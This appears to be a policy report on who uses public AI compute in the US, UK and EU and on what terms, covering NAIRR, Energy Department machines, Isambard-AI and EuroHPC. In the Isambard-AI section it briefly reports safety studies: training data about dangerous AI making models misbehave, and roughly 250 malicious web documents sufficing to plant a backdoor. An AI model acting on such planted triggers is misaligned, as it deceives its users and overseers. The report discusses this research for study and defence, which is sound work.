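| Estimated value | About $35 billion in product sales | $2 billion to $12 billion of software in the United States |

The last row does not show that gene splicing was worth more, because product sales include the value added by factories, staff and clinical trials, whereas the Apache figure covers only the software, not what people sold through their websites. We also cannot know how either technology would have fared under the other's terms.

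The Apache web server shows that a free product can attract the further development that exclusive rights are supposed to fund. Its users had the skill to repair it, and their employers gained from having a better server even if they sold no software. An experimental drug has no such users, because patients cannot improve the molecule themselves.

### Open models still need computers

Apache ran on machines that its users already had. A large AI model is as easy to copy as Apache was, but much harder to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is more than many AI chips can hold in memory. Renting eight GPUs for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000. Computing power is one of Teece's complementary assets, and an organisation with plenty of it can do far more with the weights, even if they are free to everyone.

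Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, conclude that open models need public infrastructure. They compare open AI to a library so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are free, but only people who can pay the guide get much out of them. For AI, the equivalent of the guide includes the computers that run a model, the further training that makes it a useful assistant, and the staff who maintain the service. Companies often keep the data and methods for that training private even when they publish the weights.

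Tan and colleagues add that companies can change their minds about open release. Meta's licence for its Llama models contains restrictions and lets the company revoke it, and Meta could stop releasing models. Volunteers may also improve tools and tests that mainly benefit companies with closed models. Tan and colleagues therefore want governments to help pay for running and adapting open models as well as training them, with publicly accountable institutions in charge. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, already lets researchers examine and alter the inner workings of open models without buying the hardware. This is particularly useful for safety researchers, who often need more than a model's answers.

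One objection is that the market already does most of this. Anyone with the weights can offer a model as an online service, so hosting companies have to compete on price, and users can pay for a few questions without renting a GPU. Tan and colleagues respond that these services depend on commercial decisions and on licences that may not last. Their argument is stronger for future models than for current ones. A company cannot take back weights that it released under a permanent licence and that thousands of people have copied. But it can keep its next model private, and an old model loses much of its value as better ones appear.

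Download figures suggest that openness alone does not bring users. In late May 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million monthly downloads on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and OLMo 2-7B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had 29,000. The two non-profits published much more than Meta about how they trained their models. Tan and colleagues use these figures to show that the most popular open models come from rich companies. One person or program can download a model many times, so the figures are only a rough guide to use.

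In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) studied several years of Hugging Face downloads. They found that the average size of the models had grown 17-fold, which would make them more expensive to run, and that developers were disclosing less about their training data. They also found a growing group of developers who compress and adapt other people's models, often so that the models run on cheaper hardware. Volunteers and small firms are therefore already providing some of the help that Tan and colleagues want from public institutions.

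Other evidence suggests that cheap hosting does not guarantee use either. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many open and closed models. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of use, even though they cost about six times as much on average and open models usually matched their performance within months. OpenRouter does not record the use of models that companies run on their own machines, so the study probably understates the use of open models.

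If price were the main obstacle, these developers should have switched. Habit, trust and the convenience of a finished product may matter more. Subsidised computing alone may therefore not make open models popular, which supports Tan and colleagues' point that publishing the weights is only part of making a model useful. Public hosting would most help people whom commercial services serve badly, such as safety researchers who need to look inside a model or speakers of languages that companies neglect.

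Government funding for running open models would also help some companies that don't need it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Meta and other firms that release such models would benefit, since cheaper computing leaves more profit for the companies that build products on top. A public service could reduce this benefit by reserving its free computing for research and public uses, while leaving the weights open to everyone.

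### Matching the terms to the result

No study has compared all the options for the same AI invention. The evidence favours open release when many people could build on a result cheaply, and exclusive rights when one company must spend a lot of money before anyone can use it. A funder can also combine the two, as NIH did when it secured free academic use of the mice and let DuPont keep its commercial rights. The table excludes results that are too hazardous to publish.

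| Terms | When they work best | Possible AI example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The result is cheap to copy and test, and many people may find different uses for it | A faster training method, or software for testing models | Organisations with the most computing power may gain the most |
| Free for research, paid for commercial use | Academics need a tool that also has paying customers | A costly dataset or a specialised model | Someone must decide which uses are commercial, and start-ups may have to negotiate |
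| Non-exclusive licence | Companies would use the result anyway and can afford a low, standard fee | A patented technique that improves many commercial models | The fee adds cost without protecting any licensee from competitors |
| Exclusive licence | The result needs expensive development that a rival could copy, and the inventor's help | A new chip design, or a safety device that needs years of engineering and certification | The licensee may charge too much, move slowly or shelve the invention |

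## Who uses public AI compute in the United States, and on what terms?

Most users of public AI compute in the United States are university researchers, who pay nothing and agree to publish what they find. Some companies get time as well. The programmes differ in what they ask for and in how far they have progressed:

| Programme | Main users | Price | Terms on results | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
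| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | US researchers and educators | Free | Open and publishable, with exceptions for commercial work | Running, and becoming permanent |
| Energy Department supercomputers, open use | Researchers from universities, laboratories and companies | Free | Publication | Running |
| Energy Department supercomputers, proprietary use | Mostly companies | Full cost | The user may keep results secret | Running |
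| Empire AI (New York) | The state's leading universities | Few public details | Few public details | Running |
| CalCompute (California) | Researchers and start-ups | Undecided | Undecided | Planned |

### From a task force to an operations centre

In 2020 Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to study a shared national resource for AI research. They set up a task force of 12 experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Its final report in 2023 proposed a single web portal to give researchers access to computers, data, models and training from many public and private providers, and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. The task force's main reason was that unequal access to computing "constrains the diversity of researchers in the field" and so narrows the range of ideas that AI development draws on, as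 quoted in *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

NSF started a much smaller pilot in January 2024, with $30 million of federal money and $80 million of private contributions. Federal agencies offered time on computers they already had, and companies donated computing, software and access to their models. NSF lists $30 million of support from Nvidia, including $24 million of time on its cloud service, and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. The non-profit EleutherAI offered 100,000 GPU-hours to help train a model for scientific research.

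These dollar figures value the donations at a stated price. A cloud company with idle chips may spend much less than $20 million to honour $20 million of credits. Donors can also choose what their gifts are for. Anthropic offered ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. That is the only dollar amount on NSF's list that a donor set aside for safety, and it is little more than 1 per cent of the private contributions.

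By April 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, a presentation by Antypas (2025), the head of the NSF office responsible for the pilot. Government machines supported 266 projects and industry resources 172, with some using both. The largest awards involved industry or the Energy Department. Companies therefore voluntarily supply a large part of the pilot's resources.

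The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (Government Executive, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, 2026), but NSF decided to make it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to the San Diego centre's announcement (Bruch, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

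The operations centre will run the portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computing. Its award is only $7 million a year because it pays for this work and not for new chips. If the centre spent all of that on renting GPUs at $2 an hour, it could keep about 400 running. NSF pays for large machines separately. The biggest current project, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, has about $457 million in funding and should open in the 2027 fiscal year. It will serve researchers in many sciences, including NAIRR's users.

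*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. A free national programme doesn't automatically reach the researchers with the least computing power. A researcher at a small college may never hear of it, or may lack the technical help to write a convincing request and move code to an unfamiliar machine. The essay also raises the question of whether the permanent programme will reach such institutions. The operations centre's plans for training and outreach suggest that NSF recognises the problem.

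### What pilot users give in return

Under the NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call, in 2024, any researcher or educator based in the United States could submit a proposal of up to three pages, though some machines had their own rules. Reviewers considered whether the project fitted the call's theme, whether the team could do the work, and whether it needed the computing. Successful teams had six months to finish. In return for access, they agreed to let the pilot publish their names, project titles and abstracts, and to submit two short updates and a three-page final report.

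The instructions also state that "all project results must be open and publishable". Teams are expected to publish in the scientific literature or otherwise release their results to the public. But the instructions do not mention model weights or require a particular licence, so a team could publish a paper about a model's performance, keep the weights private, and argue that it had complied. The instructions also set no penalty for a team that never publishes.

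Researchers can also get around the rule. Those who expect a project to produce commercially valuable intellectual property should contact computing providers that can accommodate it, so in practice the terms for commercial work depend on the provider. This flexibility may be sensible, since a cloud company and a national laboratory have different obligations, but outsiders can't easily tell what the public received in return for a given allocation.

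NSF does not ask for royalties or shares. The government may still have Bayh-Dole rights in an invention, because many users have federal research grants. Antypas lists 11 federal agencies that fund the pilot's researchers, along with foundations and non-profits.

Access to the NAIRR Pilot is free, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The guide recommends the pilot for jobs that need hundreds of advanced GPUs and describes small start-up allocations for testing code before submitting a full request. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on how much computing a team could ask for.

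Supply is the main limit on use. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said reviewers had approved of 50 but there were not enough resources to scale them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. When machine time is free, officials have to ration it by something other than price, so their choice of research themes strongly affects who benefits.

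### How much of the pilot is safety research?

The pilot started with safety as its leading theme. The 2024 instructions gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and put health care, the environment and education second. They listed five kinds of suitable research:

- testing and evaluating AI systems
- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
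- defending models against attacks
- ensuring that models respect society's values and obey safety guarantees

NSF now lists four goals for NAIRR, in this order: faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, wider use of public and private resources, and advances in "AI interpretability, security and trust". The order is weak evidence of what the programme does, and the projects themselves are a better guide.

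Because the pilot publishes titles and abstracts, anyone can count its safety projects. The result depends heavily on the rule for counting. One could include any project that fits one of the five aims above. A narrower rule would include a project only if its main purpose is to find or prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, for example by defending them against attack or making them easier to control. Eight projects that the organisers have publicised show how much this matters. Four come from Antypas's presentation, one from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026), and three from Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*:

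| Project | Fits the pilot's five aims? | Fits the narrower rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing backdoors, or hidden triggers that make a model misbehave | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy and robustness of compressed language models | Yes | Possibly |
| Trustworthy AI for science | Yes | Possibly |
| Testing how well AI can untie knots | Yes | No |
| AI models that stand in for large simulations | No | No |
| Tools for climate research | No | No |
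| Image-and-language models for farming | No | No |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | No | No |

Half of the eight projects count as safety research under the broad rule, but perhaps only one does under the narrow rule. The knot project, for example, evaluated AI and found that it performs worse as knots become more complex, but NSF expects the findings to guide advances in robotics. We cannot estimate the proportion for the whole pilot from these projects, because NSF and Argonne chose them as good examples to show the public.

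A random sample would be better, and there is a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, sampled AI grants that NSF's computing directorate made from 2018 to 2022. Its paper *Trust Issues* estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the money supported trustworthy AI, a category that included privacy and fairness as well as interpretability and robustness. The estimate covers grants rather than machine time and predates the pilot. But two or three people could apply the same method to the pilot's abstracts in a few days, classifying each project independently and reporting how often they disagreed.

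Usage records should count machine time as well as projects. Suppose 100 of 800 projects are safety research and use 2,000 GPU-hours each, while the other 700 use 10,000 each. Safety would make up 12.5 per cent of the projects but less than 3 per cent of the computing. Safety researchers would not necessarily be getting too little, since testing a model usually takes less computing than training one. It would be a problem if they had asked for more and been refused, so a useful record would also include rejected requests.

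NSF already breaks down allocations by scientific field, but this is of little help in identifying safety research, which is defined by its purpose rather than its field. Computer science, for example, can include both research on controlling a model and research on making it more capable.

Compute alone may not be enough for safety research. The OpenAI credits pay for access to models that run on the company's servers, so researchers can study the models' answers but not their weights. Researchers also need salaries. NSF began cancelling many grants in April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes, and a team that loses its grant may have nobody left to use free compute.

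### What the House bill would change

NAIRR has no permanent authorizing law. H.R. 2385, the CREATE AI Act, would provide one if the NSF director finds that the pilot succeeded. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a new version of the bill in June 2026. The House Science Committee adopted it, added a requirement that NAIRR's resources work together, and approved the amended bill 29–0 on 25 June. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, lists no vote by the full House.

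The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) gives access to researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profits. It also covers federal agencies, federally funded research centres, and small businesses that have received federal funding. No eligible organisation may operate in a "foreign country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

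Large technology companies are not on the bill's list of eligible users, but two provisions could let in more businesses. The heads of NSF and the White House science office could jointly make any other category of organisation eligible. The bill also waives a regulation under which the government counts a company's affiliates when deciding whether it is a small business. The waiver may be meant to help start-ups whose investors also own other firms, but it might also admit a start-up that depends heavily on a large AI company for money and computing. A separate legal requirement that small businesses be independently owned should still exclude outright subsidiaries.

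The bill lets NSF charge fees but requires a free tier. Users who want more could buy extra resources at cost, and NSF could charge different users different rates. For example, it could give every approved team 5,000 free GPU-hours, then charge universities $1 and companies $2 for each additional hour. NSF would have to set fees that keep research as NAIRR's primary purpose, and it could spend the income on the programme.

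Charging companies a fee based on cost would give NSF a simple way to stop them from using up free computing time that academics need. Companies would still get a bargain if the market price were higher than the fee. The bill lets NSF decide how much time is free and whether companies get any of it.

The bill's safety provisions are modest. NSF would have to review NAIRR's resources for safety, security, privacy and civil rights concerns, and new users would receive training that covers safety and trustworthiness. The bill's three stated purposes are to advance AI research, develop skills and expand research capacity. It does not reserve any computing for safety research, so projects to make models safer would compete on the same terms as projects to make them more capable.

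The bill also has no provisions on who owns what users create or whether they must publish it. It encourages open-source software only for the tools that run NAIRR. If it became law in this form, the publication rule would still depend on NSF's policies, which a future director could change without asking Congress. That may suit a field that changes quickly, but publication, the programme's most important public return, would have no protection in the law that created the programme.

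Finally, the bill would make NAIRR permanent, but it does not authorise a specific sum of money. It allows agencies to contribute and directs NSF to seek donations from companies, universities and other organisations.

### Could the pilot train a leading model?

In August 2025 Nagar and Eaves put NAIRR's capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. The figure matches a 2024 estimate by CSET, which added up the published specifications of the pilot's first six computing resources. It is not an official NSF figure. It is for calculations at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits. AI developers often use half precision to train models, but many scientific simulations need greater precision and run more slowly.

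Suppose someone wanted to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. That is the threshold above which SB-53, a California AI safety law, classes a model as a frontier model. Using all the resources in CSET's estimate at full speed, the training would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.77 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 26.5 million seconds, or about 307 days

Real training runs never reach full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent efficiency, the same run would take about 767 days. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because the run would require every other user to stop work for two years and six very different systems to work as one.

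The figure, which people still quote, is also out of date. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provided 87.5 per cent of the total, and CSET expected it to shut down in October 2024. The remaining machines would provide only about 0.47 exaFLOPS and would need nearly seven years at full speed, or almost 17 at 40 per cent efficiency. The pilot has added other resources since CSET made its estimate, so these numbers do not measure its present capacity.

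Researchers also received less than the machines' full capacity, since most of the machines had other users. CSET estimated that the pilot had allocated enough time for about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 3 per cent of 10²⁶, and the pilot divided it among many projects. CSET left out some hours not tied to a particular machine, but including them in proportion would raise the share only to about 4 per cent.

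A company therefore could not have used the pilot to build a leading model at public expense. Any value private firms capture from a programme of this size is more likely to come from building smaller products or using methods that academics publish.

The pilot is much better suited to safety research on existing models. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text. Suppose a team uses 100 million tokens to test whether extra training removes a dangerous behaviour from an open model with 70 billion weights. That takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than one two-millionth of 10²⁶. Eight Nvidia H100 chips could do it in about five hours at 40 per cent efficiency. The team could repeat the experiment hundreds of times with different data and still need only a modest allocation.

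Some safety questions need more computing power. Researchers who want to know how a dangerous behaviour develops during training may have to train several large models from scratch, and they cannot use small models to study a behaviour that appears only in the most capable ones. For those questions, a public programme would need either far more computing power or an agreement with a company that already has it.

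### Free and paid time on Energy Department machines

The Department of Energy owns some of the most powerful computers in the world. Researchers can compete for time on its largest machines, at Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories, through the INCITE programme. The machines include Frontier, the first to reach exascale, or a billion billion operations a second. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) encouraged NAIRR applicants to try INCITE too. AI projects have to compete with physics, chemistry and climate science for INCITE time.

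The department offers two kinds of user agreement, and companies can use either one. Under a non-proprietary agreement, the user pays nothing for machine time and agrees to publish the results. Under a proprietary agreement, the user pays the full cost and may keep the results secret.

Suppose a company needs 500,000 GPU-hours to design a new battery material with AI, and the full cost is $2 an hour. It can get the time for free if its proposal is selected and it publishes the results, or it can pay $1 million and keep them secret. It will pay if it expects secrecy to be worth more than $1 million. Otherwise it will publish, and its competitors can use the findings. Companies reveal which projects are commercial by the agreement they choose, so officials do not have to guess.

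Under the House bill, by contrast, NAIRR users could buy more time but would not be charged for keeping their results secret. A company that stayed within the free tier could keep its results private unless NSF added a publication rule. A university that published everything might still have to pay for extra hours.

The Energy Department protects the budget by recovering the full cost of the computing time it sells to companies. But if many good academic projects are waiting, an hour sold to a company may be worth more to the public than it cost to provide if one of them used it instead. The department can address this by limiting how much time it sells.

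Publication may also give the public less than it seems to. A company could use free computing time to find out which of 50 designs works best, publish the comparison, and then build the product on its own computers. Others would learn from the comparison, but the company would have a head start and own the product. It might also keep the weights of an AI model it trained on the free machine. To prevent this, a user agreement would have to list weights and code among the results the user must release.

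Using machine time at a national laboratory does not by itself trigger the Bayh-Dole Act, so any public rights in a user's invention must come from the user agreement or from other federal funding for the project.

The government is now linking its computing programmes to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, told Bruch that the NAIRR operations centre supports the mission by helping more researchers get the computing and data they need. Scientific discovery is a good use of public machines, but it will compete with AI safety work for the same computing hours.

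### New York's Empire AI and California's CalCompute

States have begun to set up their own programmes. New York's Empire AI, which is already running, is an independent consortium that gives the state's leading universities access to powerful computers for what it calls responsible AI research. Nagar and Eaves found few public details about it in 2025. Since access goes through universities, a company would normally benefit by working with a member university or using its published research. How much the company gains depends on the university's rules on sponsored research and patents, which vary.

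California's CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, is still a plan. It first appeared in SB-1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its sponsors then put it into SB-53, a less controversial bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. Nagar and Eaves point out that SB-53 does not specify how the cluster would work and only sets up a group to study it. California has therefore not yet had to decide what users would pay, who would own their models, or whether they would have to publish.

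The hardest of these decisions may be how to treat start-ups. Nagar and Eaves suggest that American start-ups can often raise private money instead, which is a good reason to put universities and non-profits first. But investors are less likely to fund a start-up that makes safety tests or open tools, since much of the benefit would go to people who never become its customers. California could admit both kinds of company but offer free computing time only for work they release openly, and charge the full cost for the rest.

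## Who uses public AI compute in other countries, and on what terms?

Britain guarantees public computing time to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI for dangers, and to a state fund that invests in British AI start-ups. The European Union provides computing time mainly to scientists and small firms. Swiss public institutions used a state supercomputer to build an open language model. India, Canada and South Korea spend much of their money on helping domestic companies.

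### How Britain's AI Research Resource changed

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. It could therefore supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if it ran continuously.

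The grant that paid for Isambard-AI began in October 2023, when the British government was especially concerned about the risks of advanced AI. The project description, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, says the money would support research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as research by universities, non-profits and public bodies. The grant terms in the university's *Schedule 1* list safety research as the first purpose and allow no commercial use of the machine.

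Under the same terms, users own the intellectual property they create unless they agree otherwise. But the university and the funder must make every reasonable effort to ensure that users share their useful results with the public and don't conduct research for private or commercial gain. A team that trained a model could therefore own it, but would have to share what it had learned. It is unclear whether this includes the weights, as it is under the American pilot's publication rule.

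The government now also treats AIRR as a tool of economic policy. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was free for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small and medium-sized firms (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In April the government gave six start-ups up to a million GPU-hours each to develop their products. The original terms banned commercial use, so the funder has presumably amended them or agreed different ones for start-ups.

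Supporters of the change can argue that start-ups need Isambard-AI as much as universities do, and that Britain gains if these companies grow at home. But every call for access so far has attracted more requests than the machine could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

### Guaranteed time for safety and for start-ups

The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) makes both guarantees, promising "dedicated compute access" to the AI Security Institute and to the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the start-up fund. Each body decides how to use its own compute time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the roadmap, but a new business and science department has since taken over its role in AIRR.

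The institute needs computing power to evaluate models, analyse the risks of the most advanced systems, and do red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Guaranteed access is valuable because a safety team may need to test a new model within days and cannot wait months for reviewers to compare its proposal with those from other fields, such as fusion energy.

But the passage that makes the promise gives no number of GPU-hours for either body, so "guaranteed" could mean 1% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity or 20%. One per cent would be about 480,000 GPU-hours, enough for many tests of existing models, while 20% would be about 9.5 million, enough to train several substantial models from scratch.

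The government has published more about the start-ups' share. Six allocations of up to a million GPU-hours each total at most 6 million, or about 13 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. In June 2026 the fund said it was doubling the computing time available to start-ups. It had received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 40 per cent more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year with no other users. The figure probably exaggerates demand, because applicants may ask for more than they need when the time is free. The fund did not say how many GPU-hours would be available after the doubling, and it has since closed the round.

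Britain has made an unusually clear commitment to safety research, but outsiders can't tell whether safety gets more compute than start-ups do. The institute could settle the question by publishing its total GPU-hours each year. That total would reveal little about which models it had tested or what it had found.

### Other ways to get time on AIRR

Everyone else applies to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. A fourth, the Innovator route, closed in January 2026.

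| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | UK firms of up to medium size | Up to 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed) | Research organisations, charities and businesses of any size | 50,000 to 150,000 |
| AI Open Access | Researchers and AI developers working on the government's science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
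| Sovereign AI | Selected start-ups that do AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million |

The Open Access call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, so six projects of the maximum size would have exceeded it. Under the rules in UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), each applicant reviewed up to five rival proposals. UKRI then sorted the applications into three tiers and could choose partly at random among the strong ones. Random choice is reasonable when reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, and it gives less-known teams a fairer chance.

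The call's priorities were engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, but not safety research. A safety team could have argued that its work counted as "novel algorithms and software tools", which fell under scientific discovery, but reviewers also scored each project on how well it fitted the priorities. A university safety researcher may do better by working with the AI Security Institute and using its compute time. For a company that makes safety tools, another option is the start-up offer, which lists "trust & assurance" among its focus areas (Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*).

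Companies that use the UKRI routes pay nothing for computing, but they must pay part of the project's total cost. British subsidy law limits the share of that cost that free computing may make up, depending on the size of the firm and how close the work is to a product. For a small firm, the limit is 70 per cent for industrial research and 45 per cent for experimental development, which is closer to the market.

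If a small firm receives computing time worth £450,000 for experimental development, the whole project must cost at least £1 million, so the firm has to spend £550,000 of its own on staff, software and other things. For industrial research, it would have to spend only about £193,000. This rule discourages companies from asking for time they don't value, but it also favours those that have already raised money. Under the Innovator rules in UKRI (2025), large companies could also apply, with computing time limited to 50 or 25 per cent of project costs, depending on the type of research. The 2026 call gives limits only for smaller firms.

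### Does the state get a share of the start-ups?

The Sovereign AI fund has £500 million to spend and can buy shares in companies as well as give them computing time. In April 2026 it announced its first investment in a company, Callosum, which makes software that lets different kinds of chips work together. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* does not give the amount invested or the share of Callosum the fund bought. The six start-ups that received computing time were not part of this deal.

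In return for the computing, the fund got a right of first refusal on future investments in "a number of" the six. This gives the fund the first chance to invest when one of those companies raises money, but it still has to pay for its shares. The government therefore overstates what the right provides when it says this ensures that the public "captures value from the deployment of national resources".

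For example, suppose a start-up uses a million free GPU-hours, worth £2 million at £2 an hour, and investors later value the company at £40 million before putting in £10 million. If the fund takes up half the new shares, it pays £5 million for 10 per cent of the company. It may make a good profit, but so would any investor who paid the same price. The free computing gives the fund the right to invest but no shares, so if the fund declines, the public has no stake.

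The right is still worth something, since investors compete to get into the best start-ups, and the fund learns a lot about a company by watching it use the machine. The right also burdens the company less than giving up shares at the start would. The fund sometimes provides both money and compute. In November 2026 it invested in Potential Sciences, which uses AI to simulate chemistry for drug design, and gave the company time on AIRR (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup*, 2026). It also backed the chip designer Fractile that month (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

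Keeping the benefits in Britain may be harder than buying shares. One of the six companies, Odyssey, has a British team and operations in California. Another, Cosine, sells AI coding tools for defence and national security, and argues that training on a British machine lets the country stop "renting its AI future from abroad". A company that needs British security customers has a strong reason to stay, but one that can sell to anyone may move its headquarters or accept a foreign buyer.

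### Prima Mente's million GPU-hours

Prima Mente, another of the six, is using several public resources to develop a private product. The company is building AI models to detect and study dementia from fragments of brain cells that leak into the blood. It works with Imperial College London and a network of 20 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, and used Isambard-AI partly because NHS patient data is so sensitive. If its test succeeds, patients could benefit greatly, and the NHS may pay for a product that its own data and a public computer helped create. The government has not said whether Prima Mente is one of the companies in which it has a right of first refusal.

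The University of Bristol reports that the company's latest model, Pleiades 2, has 100 billion weights and used 80 trillion tokens of training data. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, the training would take:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (80 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

One of Isambard-AI's chips performs about 10¹⁵ half-precision operations a second, so a million GPU-hours could provide at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would need more than 13 times that. The figures could be consistent if each token passes through only a small part of the model, as in many recent designs, or if the company also used other computers. Without knowing which, we cannot say how much of the model the public paid for. We could work this out if each project ended by publishing how many GPU-hours it had used.

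### What people did with Isambard-AI in its first year

Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. The University of Bristol describes ten of the projects. Two are safety studies, one is Prima Mente's, and the rest are mostly academic research on subjects such as heart disease, air pollution and disease in cows. The university chose these examples for publicity, so they are not representative.

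Both safety studies involved the AI Security Institute. In one, Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch and found that stories about dangerous AI made them behave badly. Stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even at only 0.1 per cent of the training data. In the other, the institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily someone could plant a backdoor in a model by publishing malicious text online. About 250 documents were enough, whatever the size of the model.

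Few universities could have afforded either experiment, because the researchers had to control the training data from the beginning. Companies also gained from the experiments. OpenAI has used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments, and any developer can use the finding about backdoors to improve its defences.

The projects differ greatly in size. Five of the ten come with a figure for computing time:

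| Project | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Prima Mente's dementia models | 1,000,000 (allocation) |
| Language models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish | More than 500,000 |
| Video models of human movement | 180,000 |
| Financial forecasting models | 50,000 |
| Air pollution model | About 380 |

The only company among the five accounts for more than half of the total. Neither safety study comes with a figure.

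In November 2026 the government published a first evaluation of AIRR, by the consultants London Economics. According to Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, it covers the set-up and early operation of the machines. An evaluation this early can record who received time, but it can't measure what the start-ups earned from it, because most have had their allocations for only a few months.

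### A machine twenty times larger

The British government plans to expand AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025 to 420 by 2030, at a cost of more than £1 billion. These figures are not comparable with the 3.77 exaFLOPS that CSET estimated for the American pilot. The British figure is apparently for faster, less precise arithmetic, since 21 exaFLOPS is almost four times the half-precision speed of Isambard-AI's chips, which is about 5.4 exaFLOPS.

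At 40 per cent efficiency and with no other users, the whole machine would take about 540 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the SB-53 threshold for a frontier model, so a company could not realistically use it to build a leading model. If AIRR grew twentyfold and its speed at half precision grew in proportion, the same training would take 27 days under the same conditions. At that size, giving one company a large part of the system could significantly affect who leads the industry, so the terms for companies will matter much more in 2030 than they do now.

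The expansion could also change who owns the machines. DSIT said it would look for private partners to design, build and perhaps operate them, and would buy some computing from cloud companies.

### The European Union's research and industry tracks

The European Union shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, more than 30 countries and three private partners. The EU provides half the public funding, and the participating states together provide the rest. When Davies and Vipra surveyed public compute in 2024, EuroHPC reserved half of its resources for researchers based in the EU and let the states decide how to use the other half. Research projects paid nothing and had to publish. Britain also belongs to EuroHPC, so its researchers and companies can use some of these machines as well as AIRR.

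Industry has separate access tracks. The 2021 EU regulation behind EuroHPC lets companies pay for commercial use, but limits this to 20 per cent of the EU's share of time on each machine. If the EU controls half of a machine's time, companies can buy at most a tenth of the total this way. The limit protects scientists because companies cannot outbid them for the rest.

The EU has since added AI Factories, which offer computing, training and advice at centres built around EuroHPC supercomputers. Start-ups and small firms with AI projects can use the machines free of charge. This helps firms that could not afford the full price, but it also lets a small company develop a commercial product without paying the fee that a larger one would. Unlike Britain's fund, the AI Factories do not normally ask for shares in return.

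The European Commission also wants companies and governments to build several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Each site could supply about 876 million GPU-hours a year, some 18 times as much as Isambard-AI. The public return would depend on how the partners divided those hours. If governments paid 35 per cent of the cost and received the same share of the hours, they would have about 307 million GPU-hours a year for scientists, public services and small firms, and the private partners could sell the rest. If governments instead accepted a discount on future services, they would have much less control over who used the site.

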